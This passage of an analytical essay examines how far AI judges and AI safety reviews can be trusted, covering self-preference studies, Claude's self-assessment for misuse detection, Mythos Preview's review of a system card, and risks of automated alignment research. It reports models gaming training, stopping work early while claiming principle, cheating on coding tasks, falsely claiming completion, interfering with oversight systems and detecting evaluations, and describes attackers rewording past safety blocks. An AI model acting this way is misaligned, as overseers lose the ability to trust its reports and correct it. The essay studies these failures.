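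The control explains the judge's mistakes but doesn't remove any of them, so someone who has to rely on the verdict is misled either way. The cause does affect the remedy, however. If Qwen judged only other models' maths answers, its self-preference could do no harm, but on these figures it would still lean towards the wrong answer about a third of the time on problems like these. A better judge would be able to solve the problem, or at least wouldn't make the same mistakes.

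### Medical answers

Doctors' questions often have no answer key, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges with one another. Eight models answered 620 questions that American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown without names and in random order. The paper measures self-preference by how much higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other seven judges rank it. Both rankings are of the same answer, so a model's score does not rise or fall just because it writes good answers.

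All eight judges ranked their own answers higher, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked the same answer | Rival answers it ranked below its own | Average rank of its answers, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% | 3.92 |
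| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | 1.89 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% | 4.39 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 6.99 |

The win rates in the third column are misleading on their own. The two Qwen judges usually ranked their own answers below their rivals', but higher than the other judges ranked them. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly every rival, but the other judges also ranked it about second. Its score of 0.97 looks moderate partly because it could raise itself by only about one place.

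The study measures disagreement with a panel of AI judges, and the panel could be wrong. Doctors had not finished their own review of the answers when Ansari and colleagues reported these results. A judge might also write and mark medical answers by the same standard. It would then rank its own answers higher than other judges do, without giving itself special treatment. Whether that is a bias depends on whether the standard is right. The study also does not control for repeated mistakes, so a judge that prescribed the wrong dose and then approved it because of the same mistake would get a positive score.

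The order of the answers does not explain the effect, since correcting for it changed nothing. The effect also persisted, at 1.26 places, when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without a list of marking criteria. In simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

### Whether labels matter

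A model judging full answers could recognise its own by their wording and layout, or simply like their style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed these cues by having ten models choose 20 sentences for a story from a list of 200 ready-made ones, each describing an event, character, setting or style. Each model did this 30 times. The models wrote no stories, and the judges scored only the selections, from 1 to 7.

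Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. Excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores reduced it to 0.003. A version of the analysis that let the judges differ also found no significant average effect, but it found differences of around half a point between judges, so the near-zero average doesn't mean that each judge was neutral.

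This result differs from the medical study's, where every judge favoured itself without seeing any names. Both studies account for differences in the quality of the work and the strictness of the judges, so the material is a more likely cause of the difference. The story task showed only which of someone else's sentences a model had chosen, without the wording, structure and clinical claims found in a medical answer. Those choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model made a selection half the time, compared with 10% by chance. Shared taste alone therefore didn't produce general self-preference in the story task, which is some reason to suspect that style or repeated mistakes produced it in the medical study.

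Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labelled each one as the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label. Who had actually made it had almost no effect. All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label, and six both raised scores for work labelled as theirs and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

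In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Ansari and colleagues had found almost the opposite. On 200 of the medical questions, revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. But the medical judges saw product names, which also bring in each model's reputation. A model may not treat its own product name as referring to itself, whereas "Your own selection" is unambiguous. The medical judges also ranked eight answers side by side, which gave them more information than a single selection and a label.

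Hiding who wrote what takes little effort and should prevent the effect that Chae and colleagues found. The medical results suggest that hiding authorship won't be enough when judges read full answers. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which should help as long as the families don't all make the same mistakes.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

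Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses Claude's assessments of its own conversations to look for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies, telling Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

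The main advantage of having Claude check its own conversations is that it takes little extra computing. A separate model would have to read the whole conversation, but Claude has just processed it, and the results are still in memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the extra computing at less than 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate checkers. Anthropic can therefore review far more conversations than it could with a checker that needs more computing.

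When Claude Fable 5 assessed its own conversations, it flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, so it was 78 times as likely to flag a conversation that the classifier flagged as one that the classifier didn't.

Most flags could still be false alarms. Suppose the classifier flags one conversation in 1,000. Out of a million conversations, Claude would flag 780 of the classifier's 1,000 and 9,990 of the others, so only about 7% of Claude's flags would match the classifier's. Anthropic deals with this partly by looking for patterns. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by organisation every night and passes on accounts with several high-priority flags in a day.

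### What agreement with the classifier shows

The reference was what Zhang and colleagues call a "stronger prompted classifier", a stronger AI system working from written instructions. The 78% therefore measures how often one AI judge agrees with another, not how often human reviewers would agree with either. It shows that a cheap check can reproduce most of the results of an expensive one, which is useful to a company that already trusts the expensive one.

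Suppose people reviewed the conversations and found 1,000 harmful ones, of which the classifier had flagged 800. If Claude flagged 78% of those 800, it caught 624. It may have caught all of the 200 that the classifier missed, or none of them, so its real detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The rate would be near the bottom of that range if Claude tended to miss the same conversations as the classifier.

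They may well share some. 凤凰网 reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, trained Claude for this task. Mythos Preview first wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude then earned rewards partly for giving conversations priorities close to those Mythos Preview gave. If the reference classifier was Mythos Preview or a closely related model, some of the agreement shows only that the training worked.

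Human checks of the reference labels would make the 78% much more informative. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises other developers to validate AI graders against human experts.

Cases that the other systems missed are better evidence than agreement with those systems, if people confirm the cases. Zhang and colleagues say that since June self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case, 凤凰网 reports, it found over 100,000 serious violations by a single customer involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Such cases show that self-assessment adds something to the other checks, but not how much misuse all of them miss. If the classifier's labels also determine what counts as a false positive, a harmful conversation that only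 Claude caught would count as one of Claude's mistakes.

### When someone has talked the model round

Andrew O'Shei, a software developer and teacher, objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (2026) that if a user has persuaded Claude to help with something harmful, asking the same model to review the exchange assumes that the persuasion wears off as soon as the reply is finished. Aisha had the same problem when she redid her fuel calculation without leaving the cabin. A small separate checker understands less, but the user hasn't been trying to persuade it.

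The objection applies to only some of the conversations. Claude reports mainly on what the user asked for, so when it has refused a request, it can flag that request without admitting a mistake. The 78% figure combines these cases with the ones where Claude helped. If Claude refused in 60% of the harmful conversations and flagged 95% of those, it would reach 78% overall by flagging just over half of the conversations in which it gave harmful help.

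Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get round the safeguards, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. It uses Claude's flags only for later review and keeps its existing real-time protections. Zhang and colleagues likewise present self-assessment as an additional layer of defence.

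Self-assessment has also been tested as the only defense against attacks. 凤凰网 reports that blocking conversations in real time cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker can see what triggered the block and try other wording. Keeping the assessment hidden prevents attackers from learning this way, which is a good reason to do it, but O'Shei's worry is a different one. An attacker who never sees the assessment may still mislead it with the same story that misled Claude.

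Larger models do better at self-assessment. In the same report's test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Claude still caught fraud and cyberattacks after the researchers removed examples of them from its training, so it seems to rely on a general understanding of harm. But Chen and colleagues found that better models can be better judges overall and still stand by their own mistakes more often, so we can't tell from higher average accuracy how well models judge themselves in the conversations that worry O'Shei.

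A direct test would compare how often Claude and a separate model flag conversations in which users manipulated Claude into giving harmful help. The result would mostly affect how reassuring a missing flag is. At the reported rates, a missing flag cuts the odds that a conversation is harmful to about 22% of what they were. If manipulation halved the detection rate to 39%, a missing flag would cut those odds only to about 62% of what they were.

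## Whether to accept an AI's verdict that a model is safe

When Claude flags a conversation, somebody at Anthropic can read it and see whether Claude was right. A judgment that a model is safe to release is much harder to check, because the evidence is many thousands of transcripts and the worst behaviour may not appear until people are using the model. Developers have begun to ask AI systems for help with this judgment too.

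### Claude Mythos Preview's review

In a system card, a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 contains a long assessment of the model's *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend and has no harmful or hidden aims. Few readers could repeat this assessment, for which experts inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand and tests generated tens or hundreds of thousands more.

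Before publishing the card, Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the assessment to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from the same family. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, which contained the vast majority of staff discussion about the assessment. It could also direct other AI agents to investigate particular points.

Anthropic asked the AI to compare the draft with those discussions and judge whether the draft misrepresented anything material, left out important concerns or had other important flaws. Anthropic also asked for a short opinion that it could publish. It explained that it wanted to be as transparent as possible without revealing commercially sensitive information, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims it couldn't support.

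The instructions also told Mythos Preview not to read or rely on discussions of earlier reviews, and named places where it might come across them. Anthropic had found that without this instruction, the model discovered its own review of the same section for Claude Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar one instead of starting from scratch. A reader of both reviews would have thought that Mythos Preview had made two checks when it had made only one.

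Mythos Preview called the draft "a broadly accurate and candid summary" and found no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omission. But it made three criticisms.

Opus 4.8 had increasingly tended to speculate about how it would be assessed by graders, the people or programs that score a model's answers during training. The draft concluded that this hadn't made the model's outward behaviour worse. Mythos Preview thought the draft should be clearer that no evaluation specifically tested for *training-gaming*, in which a model behaves well in training for the sake of its score.

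Mythos Preview also pointed to a habit that staff had discussed a good deal. Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, although evidence from inside the model suggested it was aware of taking a shortcut. The draft covered the users' complaints and the internal evidence in different places, and Mythos Preview asked for a clearer connection between them. It also asked staff to confirm that a claim about transcripts from late in training was based on a check of the version they were releasing.

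Anthropic replied that the review was broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming. It didn't respond separately to the other criticisms.

### The endorsement and the criticisms

Mythos Preview certified that the draft matched what Anthropic's staff were saying to one another, not that Opus 4.8 was safe. If the staff had all overlooked a dangerous habit, a faithful summary would have left it out, and Mythos Preview could honestly have given the same opinion.

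Even as a verdict on the draft, Mythos Preview's endorsement is only as reliable as its record of telling fair drafts from misleading ones. Suppose that nine in ten near-final drafts are fair and that Mythos Preview endorses 95% of the fair ones. If it also endorses 10% of misleading drafts, its endorsement should raise a reader's confidence that a draft is fair from 90% to about 99%. If it endorses 70% of misleading drafts, confidence should rise only to about 92%. The card doesn't include these rates. Anthropic could estimate them by planting faults in some drafts, such as deleting a serious concern or adding a reassurance that no test supports, and counting how many Mythos Preview finds.

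The criticisms depend much less on their source. Anyone with a full list of the evaluations can check whether any of them tests for training-gaming, and if none does, it doesn't matter who noticed. Anthropic's agreement settles that point fairly well. Readers can check part of the criticism about stopping early, because the card lists "excessive hesitation and early stopping" among the complaints from people who tried the model before release. Only Anthropic's staff can check which version of the model produced the late transcripts.

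The criticisms don't show independence the way a refusal from the paid inspector would, because the prompt asked for shortcomings, and a model that tries to follow instructions will usually find some. If Mythos Preview would list a few modest faults in any draft, fair or misleading, then listing some here is no evidence about whether the draft as a whole is fair, although each criticism may be correct.

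The card also contains a result that counts slightly against the reviewer, Mythos Preview. In an evaluation of how often models report dishonestly on their own coding work, its rate was roughly five times that of Opus 4.8, the model whose assessment it was reviewing. But describing one's own work is a different task from checking someone else's document, so this doesn't show that Mythos Preview misreported anything about the draft.

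Anthropic has an interest in the verdict too. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products, and so its revenue. Anthropic also chose the reviewer, wrote the prompt, decided what the reviewer could read and controlled whether anyone else would see the result. It doesn't seem to have abused this position, since it published criticisms of its own draft and admitted that the reviewer had tended to copy itself. But readers can't know what would have happened to a harsher review. Anthropic could address much of that worry by promising, before the reviewer starts, to publish every review word for word.

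### Evaluators from the same family

Claude models did much of the other judging in the Opus 4.8 assessment. Opus 4.7 summarised transcripts from Opus 4.8's training so that staff could look for worrying behaviour. It also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed the written principles that Anthropic trains its models on. In an automated audit, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 acted as investigators and tried to draw bad behaviour out of the new model.

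These models share a developer and much of their training, so they may agree only because they share assumptions. Anthropic tested whether a Claude judge gives higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and used the result as evidence that favouritism didn't influence the scores much. That test can detect favouritism triggered by a label, but not a blind spot that the judge and the judged model share. The maths judges that accepted other models' wrong answers show that a judge can be wrong in this way without favouring anyone.

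Adding reviewers from the same model family helps less than one might expect. Suppose each Claude reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws, and 15% of serious flaws are invisible to the whole family. Three Claude reviewers would still miss just over 15%. If Anthropic instead paired one Claude reviewer with an unrelated reviewer that missed 40% of flaws, and their mistakes were independent, the pair would miss only 8%. So adding one weaker reviewer can help more than adding two more Claude reviewers, if the weaker one makes different mistakes.

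Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but it also reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by the company Andon Labs. Neither belongs to Anthropic, so their tests add independence that another Claude reviewer could not, even though they covered less. The tests aren't fully independent if they rely on AI tools with the same weaknesses, or on the same ideas about which behaviour to look for.

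### Judging the output or the process

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating research by its output from evaluating it by the process that produced it. A load test on the bridge evaluates the inspector's output, while asking who trained her, who pays her and how well the bridges she inspected earlier have held up evaluates her process.

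People routinely judge decisions both by testing the output and by evaluating the process that produced it, and can often use one method in place of the other. With a safety verdict, however, the most direct test of the output would be to release the model and see whether it does the serious harm the verdict was meant to prevent. The developer therefore has to evaluate the process. When the reviewer is an AI system, this means finding out whether the reviewer itself has hidden aims and good judgment, so the developer needs a safety assessment of the reviewer before it can trust the reviewer's assessment of anything else. If an earlier AI system helped with that assessment, the developer faces the same problem with the earlier system.

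Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton argue in *Automation Collapse* (2024) that handing safety research to AI systems may save less human work than it seems to. If people trust an AI-designed safety method only because it did well in tests, they still have to show that the tests were good enough, which is about as hard as it would be for a method people designed.

How much this matters depends on how much of the work AI systems do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an early stage in which AI agents run experiments, build tests and monitor other models, while people choose the direction of research and decide what the results mean. At a later stage, the agents invent new methods and measures and write more of the safety assessments. People then act more like a funding body, reading finished work and deciding what to support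 next.

The Mythos Preview review belongs to the early stage, because Anthropic's staff wrote the assessment and an AI system commented on it. But even at this stage, AI agents make many small judgments that people may not notice. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the scenario, whether an odd response counts as bad behaviour, and how to present the results.

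### Misleading assessments without deceit

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that agents could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe even if none of them is *scheming*. By scheming, they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code that runs, have clear standards of success. Others are "fuzzy", meaning that it is hard to specify what makes an answer good, and reasonable experts may disagree. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgment is systematically flawed, and safety assessments contain many of them. Researchers can't directly measure whether a powerful model would do serious harm, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and then judge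 how far the result applies outside the tests.

Scientists have often judged this kind of question badly. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but a developer that wrongly clears a dangerous model may not.

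The training of AI researchers could make such mistakes harder to find. Developers reward work that human reviewers approve of, so training tends to remove the errors reviewers can see and leave the ones they can't. Suppose human researchers make 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so 50 survive. If AI researchers doing the same work make only 80 errors, but 70 of them are subtle, 64 survive the same review, more than in the human work even though the AIs made fewer errors to begin with.

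These agents are biased in the sense used for the bridge inspector, since their surviving errors lean towards what reviewers want to see. But they have no stake in the verdict, so anyone who looked for a motive, as people do with a paid inspector, would not find one.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't expect from a competent researcher. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. And agents can produce so much research that reviewers feel pressure to read it quickly.

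A different danger is that a verdict combining many results may treat them as independent when they share an assumption. Suppose that, before any research, the next model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then each report a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about one in 1,000. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and if it is wrong the results would be just as reassuring for a scheming model. The probability of scheming is then about one in 11. Another hundred papers based on the theory would hardly change it, because none of them would be evidence against scheming if the theory is wrong.

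Even if each paper were sound and stated its assumption on the first page, the overall assessment would still be overconfident by a factor of about 90. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share training data and weights.

This argument is mostly about future systems. For current ones, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. They accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch for now. Newer models have improved on some of them, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was its first model never to misreport flawed results in one evaluation. But evaluators already knew how to detect this kind of failure, so the improvement is weaker evidence about the errors they can't see.

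### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has also warned about AI systems that interfere with safety research. On 26 October 2026 it filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a step towards selling shares to the public. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, and that subtle misbehaviour by them could undermine the research or introduce weaknesses into future models. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss such misbehaviour.

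It also reported that models, including its own, had been involved in attempts to interfere with the systems that evaluate, grade or oversee models. AI systems assigned to assess other models had also misbehaved. Mythos Preview had a broadly similar job, though nothing in the account suggests that its review was one of the incidents.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a related warning that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly. Wang and Soni describe a draft of the prospectus in which Anthropic also said that models may detect when it is evaluating them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

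A company about to sell shares has good reason to list anything that might go wrong, because investors may sue over a risk it left out. These disclosures are therefore weaker evidence than true admissions against interest would be. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that such filings commonly contain a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic would probably warn that its models *could* undermine safety research whether it thought this likely or remote, so the warning has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Its statement that AI assessors *have* misbehaved is more informative, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident. How much this affects the value of the next verdict depends on how often it happened, since one incident in a million assessments would hardly matter and one in twenty would matter a great deal.

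The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic plays down the danger, mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Yet the warnings took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of the draft, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX. These are compatible, because a company that fears lawsuits and also wants investors has reason to mention every risk without dwelling on any of them.

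### Delegating under conditions

Someone could accept all of these warnings and still want AI systems to do more of the assessing. Human judgment is also flawed on these tasks, and there are too few human experts to read everything, so a developer that insists on human review may end up with less review.

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, which draws on proposals by Carlsmith and others, starts with an agent that people have confirmed is not scheming, rather than with trust in whatever the latest model concludes. That agent helps to assess a slightly more capable successor, which helps to assess the next one, and so on. If each step is small, each agent should understand its successor well enough to assess it. People give up primary responsibility only when the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

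If that last condition were met, keeping people in charge would mean preferring worse judges, which is hard to defend in a safety assessment. But it is hard to know whether it has been met. We can easily test whether agents write better code than people do. To test whether they are better at deciding what ambiguous results imply about a model, somebody has to mark the answers, and human marking is unreliable on these questions.

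Small chances of error also add up along the chain. If each assessment has a 98% chance of being right when the earlier ones were, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 82%. One wrong assessment can make later ones unreliable, because the wrongly cleared agent will help assess its successor.

A defender of the plan can fairly answer that people who were right 98% of the time would also have only an 82% chance of getting all ten assessments right. The case against delegating therefore depends on the claim that AI-produced assessments contain more hidden errors than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect this but do not measure it. If measurements showed the opposite, the same argument would favour the agents.

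Researchers have two main ideas for making agents trustworthy on tasks that people can't grade. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over, but confirming that it has requires some way to judge the harder task. The other is to split a hard judgment into easier pieces. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue over a claim until a person only has to decide one crucial point. This should help when an answer has a single faulty step. It helps less with the ten papers that share an assumption, since a person could judge every paper correctly and still combine them wrongly.

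### Ignoring AI verdicts, or accepting them unless refuted

A developer that ignored what AI systems conclude about safety would avoid all of these problems, but it would lose correct warnings along with the mistaken verdicts. A warning is often easy to check, as with the missing test for training-gaming, and ignoring a correct one because an AI system raised it would be the genetic fallacy at its most harmful. The developer would also lose correct clearances. That seems less serious, since people can do the assessment themselves, but it leaves them less time for a model that worries them more. These people may also work for a company that wants to release the model, in which case excluding the AI reviewer doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

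A more trusting developer might accept a clearance unless somebody refutes it. How well this works depends on the people trying to refute it. If they can't see the evidence, or have only a weekend to read it, their failure to find a mistake gives the developer almost no reason to trust the clearance.

Suppose that people working without AI would catch 60 of every 100 unsafe models and release the other 40. The developer then adds an AI reviewer, holds back every model the AI rejects, and releases the models the AI clears unless people find a problem.

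| Unsafe models the AI reviewer clears | Share of those that people then catch | Unsafe models released, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 20 | 10% | 18 |
| 60 | 60% | 24 |
| 60 | 10% | 54 |

If people check as carefully after the AI clears a model as they did before, and spot the flaws it missed as easily as any others, then even a poor AI reviewer reduces the number of unsafe models released below the 40 that people would release alone. But people may catch far fewer flaws after a clearance, perhaps because they trust the AI and read less carefully, or because the flaws it missed are hard for anyone to see. In that case, a developer with a poor AI reviewer releases 54 unsafe models and would have done better to ignore it. With a good AI reviewer, the developer even then does better than it would without one, although the human check adds very little.

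The table counts only unsafe models, so an AI reviewer that rejected every model would look perfect in it, even though it would also hold back every safe one.

How much harm a mistake would do also matters. In the cost example for conflicted deals, reviewers had to catch two thirds of wrong decisions for review to be as cheap as voiding. If a wrong decision cost a hundred times as much, they would have to catch 99.7%. This would seem to favour automatic voiding, provided someone better can decide again, as an impartial judge usually can. A developer that discards an AI's assessment of a very capable model may have nobody impartial who can redo the assessment. It can still withhold the model until somebody can, an option a court doesn't have when it must settle a dispute.

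Developers could investigate every serious warning from an AI reviewer, but require other evidence of safety before releasing a model that the reviewer has cleared. This keeps most of the benefit of the warnings and limits the damage from a false clearance. But if the reviewer raises too many false alarms, staff will spend too much time on them and eventually stop reading them carefully.

### Substitutes for direct evidence

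If a developer can't check a verdict directly, it can test the reviewer on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can mark but non-experts can't, to test whether a method helps non-experts reach the right judgment. They also suggest using research projects that finished after the AI's training data ends, so that the AI can't recall the results. In another experiment they propose, one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help.

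Such records can be quite informative. If a reviewer finds all of 300 planted errors, its miss rate for similar errors is probably below 1%. But people can only plant errors they have thought of, and the flaw that matters may be one that nobody thought of. The reviewer may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 very consistently rated transcripts of its real use inside the company as more realistic than transcripts from most of its evaluations. A model that can tell the two apart could be more careful when it suspects a test. Planting errors in real drafts, without announcing which drafts contain them, would make the test harder to recognise.

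Testers could use the same planted errors to measure how much the mistakes of reviewers from different developers overlap. The important figure is the number of errors that all the reviewers miss.

Outside evaluators can look at evidence the public can't see. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, spent about eleven weeks in 2026 analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the work. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

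This finding was about the pace of development, not whether a particular model is safe, but it shows how access can help. A reader with only the public report could have checked every sentence without finding the problem, just as the town engineer could repeat the inspector's three passed tests without learning about the other seven.

METR's access also led one of its staff, Ajeya Cotra, to a different verdict from Anthropic's. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra said that, from her reading of the policy and her colleagues' findings, the company seemed to have crossed that threshold already. thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and gives METR's range for the speed-up, about 1.3 to 3 times. At the lower end, the case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold would be much weaker.

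METR doesn't accept payment for its work and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It therefore has less to gain from a favourable verdict than Anthropic does, but it still needs the companies' cooperation for its next study. Its small size is another limit. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks six researchers are better than none but doubts that the six Anthropic has admitted can audit a leading AI company, because just keeping up with its internal documents will take most of their time.

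Anthropic also removed parts of METR's report before publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, and he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check. The concern about helping other companies speed up is serious if faster progress is dangerous. But readers can't see the missing analysis, so they have to rely partly on what they know about METR when deciding how far to trust its conclusions.
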